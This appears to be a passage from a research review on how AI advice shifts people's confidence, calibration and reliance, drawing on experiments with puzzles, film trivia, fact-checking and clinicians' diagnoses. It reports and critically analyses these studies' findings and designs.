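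The researchers attribute the change in reported confidence mainly to imitation, as in earlier experiments where people working in pairs came to report similar confidence. They rule out learning because accuracy did not change across the blocks. They also argue that the AI did not simply make everyone more confident, since some people who started out more confident than the AI became less so.

However, regression to the mean could also explain the movement from both sides. People whose average confidence is unusually high or low in one block tend to be closer to the middle in the next, even without any intervention. No group completed all three blocks without an AI, and everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's confidence moved towards 80.4% than that the AI's confidence caused the movement. Randomly assigning participants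 an AI with an average confidence of 65% or 95% would test whether it did.

Wolczynski and colleagues looked for a related carry-over in their finance experiment but found no evidence that an AI that sometimes withheld its advice changed people's initial confidence on later questions. This doesn't contradict the income study, because the finance experiment compared two patterns of advice and didn't test whether people copied a displayed level of confidence.

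#### Effects on calibration and reliance

Moving towards the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on where they start. In the second block, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80.4% worsened their calibration. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident. Moving towards the AI generally helped them too, though it could eventually raise their confidence above their accuracy.

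Li and colleagues also report that more accurate participants stopped being more confident than less accurate ones. The correlation between participants' accuracy and confidence was 0.17 in the first block, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The correlation was weak to begin with, and with 270 people a fall of this size could be due to chance.

Among the 90 participants who made the final decision themselves, those with a larger calibration error under-relied on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34), over-relied on it less (−0.23) and had lower final accuracy (−0.22). Most of the calibration error was overconfidence, and overconfident people tend to keep their own answers whether the AI is right or wrong. This AI was right much more often than the participants were, so keeping their own answers lowered their accuracy overall.

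Miscalibration hurt joint accuracy more when a rule picked the more confident answer (the correlation between calibration error and joint accuracy was −0.43). Under that rule, a person who reports 85% confidence but is right 64% of the time overrules an AI that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Neither correlation shows that the AI's influence caused the harm, since some participants would have been overconfident anyway.

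The change in *final* confidence was larger. For participants who made the final decision, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points before they saw its answers to 3.0 points afterwards. The gap was 3.3 points for final answers that matched the AI's and 6.8 for those that did not. Their final answers matched the AI's in 88% of cases, including 19% in which they had switched to the AI's answer. Someone who follows an AI this often, when it is right 80% of the time, should be roughly 80% sure of the final answer. That much confidence is not justified for answers they give alone, which were still right only 64% of the time.

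### When the AI shows how sure it is

An AI's displayed confidence can also affect whether people take its advice on the question at hand. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle and rated their confidence, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence. They could then revise their own answer and rating. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided.

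The researchers classed the AI's confidence as well calibrated in 8 puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and as badly calibrated in 7, where it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. In the other 5, the AI's confidence was medium. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the badly calibrated ones.

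People accepted wrong advice more readily when it was labeled high-confidence. Automation bias, the index described earlier for giving up right answers after wrong advice, was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice. The corresponding index for rejecting right advice was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice, so people mostly rejected correct advice when it was labeled low-confidence.

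The 20-point and 2-point gains both come from advice given by one AI, so participants had no separate systems to learn to tell apart. Everyone saw all the puzzles in the same order, and the researchers sorted them by whether the AI's confidence label matched the truth. Anyone who followed high labels and ignored low ones would do well on the puzzles where the label matched and badly on the rest. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the bad calibration, because they rated the AI as slightly less useful on the badly calibrated puzzles (2.09 against 2.21 out of 4). People who had solved a puzzle themselves could have noticed a confident mistake, but the difference is small. Usefulness ratings differed more by label, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

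Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured people's final confidence after they saw verdicts from a real language model. The study showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. Half the verdicts were wrong, and half came with a certainty score above 50%. Participants could read the two documents behind each verdict, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7.

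| | Used the AI's verdict | Average confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 73% | 5.82 |
| Verdict wrong | 36% | 5.68 |
| AI certainty high | 63% | 5.88 |
| AI certainty low | 47% | 5.63 |

Warren and colleagues found that people were slightly more confident when the AI's verdict was correct and when the AI was more certain, but both differences were far smaller than the changes in what people did. Explanations made no detectable difference to confidence. The study did not ask for confidence before showing the verdict, so these differences are between claims, and we can't tell whether anyone's confidence rose. Because there were only eight claims, those with correct or more certain verdicts may also have been easier to judge.

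High confidence after a wrong AI verdict is not necessarily a bad sign. Someone could be very sure that a claim needed more research, which was the better choice when the verdict was wrong. Studies of final confidence need to make clear whether people are rating how sure they are that an answer is true or that they made the right decision about the AI.

### Justified updating or borrowed certainty

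When AI advice makes people more confident, the increase is justified only to the extent that the advice has made their final answer more likely to be right. An increase after the AI agrees with someone's answer may or may not be justified, because agreement is evidence for the answer only if the AI would have been less likely to agree with a wrong one.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, separated the two possibilities with virtual human advisers in the dot task. In one experiment, 46 people, who were right about 70% of the time alone, received advice from four advisers whose accuracy and rate of agreement the researchers set separately. Two of them show how much agreement can differ in value:

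| | Accurate adviser who often disagrees | Inaccurate adviser who often agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 80% | 60% |
| Agrees when the participant is right | 79% | 79% |
| Agrees when the participant is wrong | 17% | 83% |
| Participant's chance of being right after agreement | 92% | 69% |

Participants should become much more confident when the accurate adviser agrees with them, but their confidence should not change when the inaccurate adviser agrees, because that adviser shares most of their mistakes.

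Participants who never saw the correct answers rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Advisers who often agreed with them also changed their confidence more, though the advisers' accuracy had some influence. Even participants who got feedback after every trial gave extra weight to advisers who often agreed with them.

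Agreement can be a reasonable guide to an adviser's accuracy when the adviser's errors are independent of the person's. If a person is right 70% of the time, such an adviser will agree with them in 62% of cases if it is 80% accurate, and in 54% if it is 60% accurate. In a separate experiment with independent errors, people who received no feedback were influenced more by the more accurate advisers. Agreement becomes misleading when the adviser makes the same mistakes as the person, which AI systems often do.

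Consulting several AIs can make this worse if they share errors. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared unanimous and divided panels of AI advisers on predictions about income, reoffending and dating. With three AIs, average confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points when the panel was unanimous and fell by 0.21 to 0.23 when it was divided. A unanimous panel of five raised confidence by about as much, 0.34 to 0.49 points. People were therefore not treating each extra AI as independent evidence, which would be sensible if the AIs tend to make the same errors. However, people who were already very confident also had little room to go higher.

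Rises in confidence are most worrying when the AI's advice is bad. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer, while others had no money at stake. AI advice nearly doubled reported confidence overall, with a larger rise among people who had no money at stake. It also made people less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong. A single rise in confidence after wrong advice proves little, because people can't be expected to recognise every wrong answer. But if the AI is wrong often enough that the average rise in confidence exceeds the gain in accuracy, the extra confidence is unwarranted. Explanations in the puzzle study similarly raised confidence slightly without improving accuracy.

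To tell the two apart, researchers need initial and final answers, a confidence rating for each and an answer key. They can compare final confidence with accuracy separately for answers the AI confirmed, answers people switched to and answers people kept despite the AI's disagreement. In the 200-case example, the AI confirms 124 answers and 90% of them are right, so an average confidence of 90% would be justified. If the user and the AI shared more errors and only 75% were right, the same average would be 15 points too high. An overall average could hide this overconfidence, because it can be cancelled out by underconfidence in answers people switched to, which participants in the dot experiment seemed to show.

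Experiments could also vary the advice itself. If people know that an adviser is choosing at random, its agreement should not make them any surer. To test whether people imitate an AI's displayed confidence, researchers could change that number at random, keep the AI's answers the same, and make clear that the number is meaningless. Some participants should rate their confidence twice with no advice in between, since reconsidering an answer may itself change how sure they feel.

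Fregosi and colleagues published a dataset with both confidence ratings for every puzzle, but they used the changes in confidence only as part of a combined score for appropriate reliance. Analyzing confirmed, switched and kept answers separately would show whether a confident label made people surer than the AI's 50% accuracy justified.

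## Confidence and correctness among people using chatbots

People with a chatbot tend to report more confidence in their answers than people without one, even when the chatbot is often wrong. Experiments that also record accuracy show how much of the extra confidence is justified.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

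Some participants had an optional GPT-4o chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. At the end, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers from 0 to 100.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 238 could use the assistant and 121 worked alone. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

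| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| With AI, all puzzles | about 51% | 77.0% |
| With AI, when it was right | 71.0% | not asked separately |
| With AI, when it was wrong | 31.5% | not asked separately |

Access to the assistant raised users' confidence by 11.7 points but their accuracy by only about 5, because its wrong answers cancelled much of the benefit of its right ones. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points, and the assistant increased this overconfidence to about 26 points.

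Participants' confidence hardly depended on how many wrong answers the assistant gave. It fell by an estimated 1.1 points with each additional faulty puzzle, and the interval, from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 0.6, included no change. This null result is more informative than most because we can calculate how far confidence should have fallen. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower on faulty puzzles, so each additional one out of seven lowered a participant's overall accuracy by about 5.6 points. If participants had fully recognized this drop, their confidence would have fallen by about the same amount, which is well outside the interval.

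The 79.8% measures agreement, not switching, because Shaw and Nave did not record first answers. Some people would have fallen for the tempting answer without any help. Those working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If all their errors were the tempting answer, and people who consulted the assistant would otherwise have done equally badly, the formula for inferring switching gives:

*(0.798 − 0.542) ÷ (1 − 0.542) ≈ 56%*

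The true rate would be higher if people working alone often made other mistakes, and lower if the people who consulted the assistant were worse at these puzzles than average. Either way, the assistant probably caused people to drop or never reach many right answers, since accuracy on the faulty puzzles was 14 points lower than among people working alone.

#### Confidence in each answer

In Study 3, 450 people recruited online could use an AI assistant on every puzzle but one, and rated their confidence after each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the assistant and 77.5% on the puzzle they did alone. Their accuracy was about 56% with the assistant and 53% alone. Confidence and accuracy therefore rose by similar amounts, and most of the overconfidence was present without the AI.

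More troubling, participants were about equally confident whether the assistant was right or wrong, although they answered 74.4% of the puzzles correctly when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. Their confidence still predicted correctness to some extent. Among answers given with the assistant available, ten more points of confidence were associated with 22% higher odds of being right, after controlling for whether the assistant was right. This is equivalent to going from a 50% chance of being right to about 55%.

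Shaw and Nave also randomly assigned some participants to receive 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and to learn after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Their accuracy on puzzles with the assistant was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the others, but their confidence was no higher. They were less overconfident because they were more accurate, not because they felt less sure. The same participants received both the payment and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

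### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. The uniform is white and red, but the model described it at different times as blue, bright yellow, and white with dark blue trim.

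Each participant was asked six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Starting with Study 1b, the second of the five experiments, the AI's advice came from three recorded answers to each question. Only the 812 participants in Study 2 were asked for their confidence, and half of them could win or lose 10 cents on each answer they gave.

| Study 2 | Correct | Declined to answer | Average confidence (0–100) |
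|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

Without the AI or payment, people's average confidence was within about two points of their accuracy. With the AI, their average confidence was 66 points higher than their accuracy. The effect is much larger than in the puzzle experiments, probably because people can check a puzzle by doing the arithmetic, while someone who doesn't remember the film can only rely on the AI's answer.

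The 10% accuracy is also about what people would have scored by copying every AI answer. Of the 18 recorded answers, one is clearly correct under the scoring key (a green turtle in the film *Momo*), and another, the white uniform, probably is. Someone who always copied would average between 6% and 11%. Participants without payment asked for the AI's answer to an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so most of them probably did little besides copy.

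#### Declining to answer

The AI almost eliminated "I don't know" in all five experiments. Without payment, the rates of declining were:

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live AI | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| Study 3, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

In Study 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it, so the drop doesn't depend on people deciding to consult the AI.

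The 17% in Study 2 is much lower than the other rates without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess, so they removed the question from the next experiment, where the rate rose to 32%. These were separate experiments with different participants, so this is only suggestive evidence that asking for confidence changes what people do.

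#### Payment for accuracy

With equal rewards and penalties, people should answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Payment made participants a little more cautious about the AI. They asked for its answer on an average of 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Among people with AI advice, payment raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points in each of the three experiments that tested it. Payment had no detectable effect on how often people declined to answer in Study 2, but in Studies 3 and 4 it raised that rate among people with the AI from 1 or 2% to 7 or 8%.

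Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be smaller when the AI was available. None of the three experiments supported the prediction. Payment and the AI seemed to affect declining separately, and the AI's effect was far larger.

The remaining overconfidence cost participants money. In Study 2, paid participants with the AI answered about 81% of the questions incorrectly, so they lost an average of 38 cents over six questions under the payment rule. They would have gained about 28 cents if their stated confidence had been accurate. Paid participants without the AI lost about 7 cents.

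### Overestimating AI-assisted scores

Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, arranged for the AI to be wrong. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) let it answer normally. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with GPT-4o available in a chat window. Participants had to send at least one message about each problem and rate their confidence in each answer. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

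| | Problems out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Average score with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| Participants' estimate of that score | 16.50 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.65 |
| Average score in an earlier study without AI | 9.45 |

Participants scored more than three points higher than the people in the earlier study, but overestimated their scores by about the same amount. On average, they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. Their confidence averaged 82.5 out of 100 when they were right and 77.0 when they were wrong. The area under the curve for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones by confidence was only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

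This first study can't show that ChatGPT caused the overestimation, because people often overestimate their scores without help. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people were overconfident by about 25 points on the puzzle they did alone. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 452 people, which included its own group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. They report the same pattern.

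Participants' main error seems to have been overestimating ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved about 17.7 problems by itself, four more than it did. (The spread of their answers implies a few impossible entries above 20, so the true average is probably a little lower.) Anyone who believed this about ChatGPT and mostly followed its answers would expect to score about 16 or 17. Participants estimated they would have solved only 11.6 without it, so they were not simply claiming the AI's ability as their own.

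Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21) and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

#### Output, understanding and self-assessment

Fernandes and colleagues modelled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves most, separately from noise and a general tendency to overestimate. They found the effect in an earlier sample without AI but not among ChatGPT users. The lowest scorers did overestimate by more than the highest scorers, by 4.5 points against 1.7, but general overestimation combined with noise can produce such a gap. The finding differs from some commentators' claim that AI strengthens the effect.

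Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses this result to argue that AI separates the quality of people's work from their understanding of the subject. When people work alone, the quality of their work is a rough guide to how much they understand. With AI, a novice can produce expert-looking work without gaining an expert's understanding. If novices judge their ability by that work, they rate themselves higher, and their calibration stays the same or gets worse. Koch expects this effect to be weaker among people with other evidence of their ability, such as professional experience or regular feedback.

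Koch's argument explains how people can improve their results and still misjudge them, but it goes beyond what these experiments show. Koch reviews other people's studies and presents no new data. Fernandes and colleagues measured scores and self-assessments, not understanding, and their participants distinguished between what they could do with ChatGPT and without it.

The best evidence Koch cites on understanding is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost 1,000 students. Those who practised with a plain GPT-4 assistant did 48% better during practice, then 17% worse than other students when they no longer had it. This shows that good assisted work can hide poor learning. To test the whole argument, researchers would need to measure assisted performance, unaided performance and confidence in both for the same people.

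### The objection about rigged errors

In ordinary use, a chatbot is right far more often than it was in the puzzle and film experiments. People who have found it reliable have good reason to follow it and to feel confident afterwards. An experimenter who secretly makes the chatbot fail can make this reasonable trust look like gullibility.

As a complaint about the size of the harm, this objection is largely right. In Study 1 of the puzzle experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would get:

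*0.95 × 71.0% + 0.05 × 31.5% ≈ 69%*

That is 23 points better than working alone. Access to the assistant would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

Overconfidence would shrink too. Extrapolating from the weak link between faulty answers and confidence suggests that users of the better assistant would be about 81% confident, which is 12 points too high. People working alone were overconfident by 20 points. The behaviour that appears to inflate confidence with the rigged assistant would therefore look like better calibration if the assistant were good. The projection is rough because people might check even less if errors were rare, but it shows how much the main results depend on the error rate the researchers chose.

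The film questions are an even more extreme case. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Confidence of 76% in an answer from one of those models may be about right.

#### The researchers' replies

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they made the AI wrong on purpose, because when advice is good, following it is sensible, and researchers can't tell whether people have stopped judging for themselves or are dividing the work efficiently. They weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

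The reply justifies the design but only partly answers the objection. Participants didn't know the advice was bad, and whether they acted reasonably depends on what they could have known. A better argument is that paid participants saw the same kind of advice yet got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to do so. But payment closed only a small part of the gap, and unpaid volunteers have little reason to work hard at film trivia.

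Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, and write that what they call "cognitive surrender" is "not inherently irrational". They worry that people may not know when they have deferred. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that someone using a calculator hands over one sum but stays in charge of the reasoning, whereas someone who surrenders to an AI adopts its decision as their own without noticing.

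Shaw and Nave reasonably distinguish surrender to an AI from offloading, the sensible use of a tool, but their experiments don't measure this distinction. When the assistant was wrong, they counted following it as surrender and overriding it with a right answer as offloading. By this count, 73.2% of the cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the assistant's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who knowingly relied on a tool they believed was nearly always right. To tell these people apart, researchers would need to know what participants checked and whether they realised they were relying on the AI.

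#### Whether people notice a bad assistant

The objection assumes that people trust a chatbot because they have found it reliable, so they should stop trusting one that keeps failing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this using questions in physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and answered again after each discussion. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

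The researchers varied how often the AI was right in the first four conversations, then looked at whether people adopted its answer in the fifth.

| | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

People adjusted their trust to the AI's record only when someone told them the correct answers. Without feedback, they were no less willing to follow an assistant that had been wrong every time. Trust also tended to start high and fall when people saw errors.

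This supports part of each side's case. Participants in the rigged experiments mostly lacked the feedback they needed to spot a bad assistant, so it is unfair to blame them for failing. But people often ask chatbots questions whose answers they can't check, so they would be slow to discover that a normally reliable chatbot was unreliable for their kind of question. Someone who asks a good chatbot about familiar topics can reasonably be very confident in its answers, but they may feel just as sure on harder or more obscure questions, even when the chatbot is much less accurate.

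### What average confidence and accuracy leave out

Comparing averages can show whether access to a chatbot makes people more confident or changes their accuracy, but not whether people who felt more confident in their own answers were less likely to accept the chatbot's.

Suppose three groups each disagree with an AI on 100 two-option questions. Each group starts with a confidence of 90 on half the questions and 50 on the other half. The AI is right half the time at each confidence level, and people follow its right and wrong answers equally often.

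| | Switches on 50 confident answers | Switches on 50 unsure answers | Average initial confidence | Switching rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 40 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 25 | 25 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Group C | 40 | 10 | 70 | 50% | 50% |

Confidence makes people keep their own answers in group A and makes no difference in group B, while in group C more confident people switch more often. All three averages are identical. Average final confidence could also be identical, since people may become more confident whether they keep or change their answer.

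The puzzle and film experiments can't separate these groups because participants gave no answer of their own before they could see the AI's. We therefore don't know which answers they changed or how sure they had been. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study and Shaw and Nave's third, participants rated each answer, but these ratings measure only their final confidence.

People could choose whether to use the puzzle assistant, and they ignored it almost half the time, perhaps because they felt sure of their own answers. If so, their initial confidence influenced acceptance before they saw any advice, and the follow rates of 92.7% and 79.8% cover only the cases where people were unsure enough to ask.

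Jones and colleagues recorded first answers and initial confidence, so they could examine both how the chatbot affected confidence and whether confidence predicted acceptance. In their first experiment, 123 students finished with one of the questions they had felt least sure about, and the AI always argued against their answer. Their confidence rose from 21 to 76, on a scale where 0 means a pure guess, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

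Across all the conversations in which the AI disagreed, students were also less likely to adopt its answer when they were initially more confident in their own. The odds fell by about 11% for each additional ten points of initial confidence. An increase of a quarter of the scale corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.74, at the weak end of the range in earlier experiments. The size of the link is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which students felt either very sure or very unsure.

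Confidence may also affect how well people judge AI advice. Over their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for right answers than wrong ones, but only among participants who were initially very confident. It could persuade less confident participants of a wrong answer about as easily as a right one.

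## Doctors' confidence and their response to AI diagnoses

The people in the puzzle and film experiments had no special skill at the task, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. A doctor's confidence in a diagnosis may come from real skill, and wrongly accepting or rejecting the AI's advice can harm a patient. In most of the experiments described here, the AI was more accurate than doctors working alone, so doctors often lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

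Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. They report that wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate in nearly every study that examined its effect, but that experts and people with higher self-confidence were less likely to follow it. The finding about experts is supported by two studies and the one about self-confidence by a single pilot study.

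### The evidence that confident doctors resist wrong advice

In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021), 50 general practitioners (GPs) diagnosed ten skin lesions from photographs and short patient histories. They also chose what to do next and rated their confidence. They then saw the output of a fictitious AI and could revise all three answers. The AI was right about eight lesions, but it classified one harmless lesion as malignant and one malignant lesion as harmless.

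| | Correct diagnoses before AI | After AI | Confidence before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday lesions, AI right (5) | 73.6% | 86.8% | 66.8% | 79.5% |
| Hard lesions, AI right (3) | 37.5% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| AI wrong (2) | 46.0% | 22.0% | 60.0% | 65.7% |

The wrong AI output reduced correct diagnoses by 24 points, while average confidence rose by 5.7 points. Only five of the 50 GPs correctly disagreed with the wrong diagnoses. These five had rated their confidence in dermatology higher than the other 45 had. The review's claim about self-confidence is based only on this difference.

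This evidence is thin because the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and Micocci and colleagues compared the two groups on many characteristics, so one such result could easily have arisen by chance. The ratings also describe general self-confidence, not how sure a GP felt about either lesion.

Skill explains why the five GPs rejected the wrong output as well as confidence does. They used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, more regularly than the others, and this difference was clearer than the one in confidence. Doctors who practise more dermatology probably recognise more lesions and also feel more confident. The five could therefore have rejected the output because they knew the answer, whatever their confidence.

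### Confidence after wrong advice

Jackson and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' confidence in their decisions, which seems to contradict the pilot, where confidence rose. They base this on two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of electrocardiograms, and note an exception in a study of antidepressant prescribing. The rise in the pilot was too small to distinguish from chance, and Micocci and colleagues concluded that the wrong output had not affected confidence. Still, we might expect confidence to fall when accuracy drops by half.

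In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron, Utikal and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists each judged whether 100 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They later saw the same images with a neural network's classifications, which were correct 81.9% of the time. They rated their confidence both times.

| Who was right at first | Share of cases | Confidence before AI | After AI | Change |
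|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | 67.9% | 80.3% | +12.4 |
| Neither | 8% | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| Only the AI | 27% | 60.8% | 46.0% | −14.8 |
| Only the dermatologist | 10% | 63.2% | 47.9% | −15.3 |

The dermatologists lost about as much confidence when the network's correct advice contradicted them as when its wrong advice did. They became more confident when the network made the same mistake they had. Their confidence rose or fell depending on whether the network agreed with them, with little sign that they could detect its errors.

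When the network was wrong, doctors' confidence fell by about 5 points on average, because the network contradicted a right answer slightly more often than it confirmed a wrong one. If doctors always reacted this way, wrong advice would raise their average confidence whenever more than about two-thirds of it confirmed their own mistakes.

The GPs may have been close to that point on one of their two lesions. Before seeing the AI's diagnosis, 68% of them had misdiagnosed the harmless lesion, so most already suspected something worse when the AI called it malignant. Their confidence rose from 58.5% to 67.0%. On the malignant lesion, which 60% had diagnosed correctly, confidence rose only from 62.5% to 64.0%. These results fit that explanation, but they come from two lesions, and the GPs who were wrong had not necessarily chosen the same diagnosis as the AI.

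Doctors can also stay confident when they change their diagnosis after seeing an AI's. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Half of them judged the videos alone and then with an AI that was right in 85% of these assessments. In 91 cases they corrected a mistake, and their confidence rose from 3.44 to 4.23 on a scale from 0 to 9. In 31 cases they replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, and their confidence rose from 2.80 to 3.77. The second rise could be chance, but there was no sign of a drop in confidence that would have warned them of the mistake. The other half judged the videos with the AI first and then without it, and their confidence fell although their accuracy did not.

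Finally, "lower confidence" can mean lower than before the advice or lower than after correct advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports that physicians often relied on wrong advice about chest X-rays but felt less confident about it. Confidence was measured only after the advice, so wrong advice may have lowered it or just raised it less than correct advice did. The pilot's results also fit the second, weaker meaning. The GPs' confidence rose by an average of about 8.5 points on the eight lesions where the AI was right and 5.7 points on the two where it was wrong.

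### Sound advice that doctors reject

The GPs were too ready to follow the AI, but specialists can be too reluctant. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw a simulated AI's verdict, which they knew was right about 80% of the time, and could revise their ratings.

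The dermatologists took up correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they had been wrong (10.04%). They kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). As in the hotel-review experiment, this rate mostly reflects a habit of keeping one's own answer. The dermatologists gave up correct answers after wrong advice (14.4%) more often than they corrected wrong answers after correct advice.

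The scoring exaggerates this imbalance. Küper and colleagues counted the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was scored as going from right to wrong without calling it benign. A dermatologist who was firmly wrong had to move much further to be scored as right. On a finer measure, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

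Nearly all the mistakes doctors made in using the AI's advice came from ignoring it when it was right. In 1,245 cases they kept a wrong answer although the AI was right, while in 82 they dropped a right answer after wrong advice. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted every AI diagnosis.

#### What the dermatologists' confidence showed

Küper and colleagues inferred confidence from the slider, counting answers in the outer fifth at either end as confident. More confident dermatologists gave the AI's advice less weight and more often kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. They were also more experienced and more accurate. Küper and colleagues detected no link between confidence and accepting correct advice, so they concluded that confidence did no harm in itself. In their view, confident dermatologists resisted the AI when they believed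 it was wrong.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. As in the study of moral dilemmas, extreme answers have to move further before they count as changed, which alone would link "confidence" to keeping right answers. The lack of a link between confidence and accepting correct advice is also hard to interpret, because the dermatologists accepted so little correct advice that confident ones could hardly have accepted much less.

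#### Clinicians who mostly accepted the AI

Clinicians resisted AI diagnoses less in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), which tested three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents on 100 images of the eardrum. They diagnosed the images alone, then again three months later with a neural network that was right on 95 of them. The network's main diagnosis differed from the clinician's first one 499 times, and clinicians accepted it in 79.2% of these cases.

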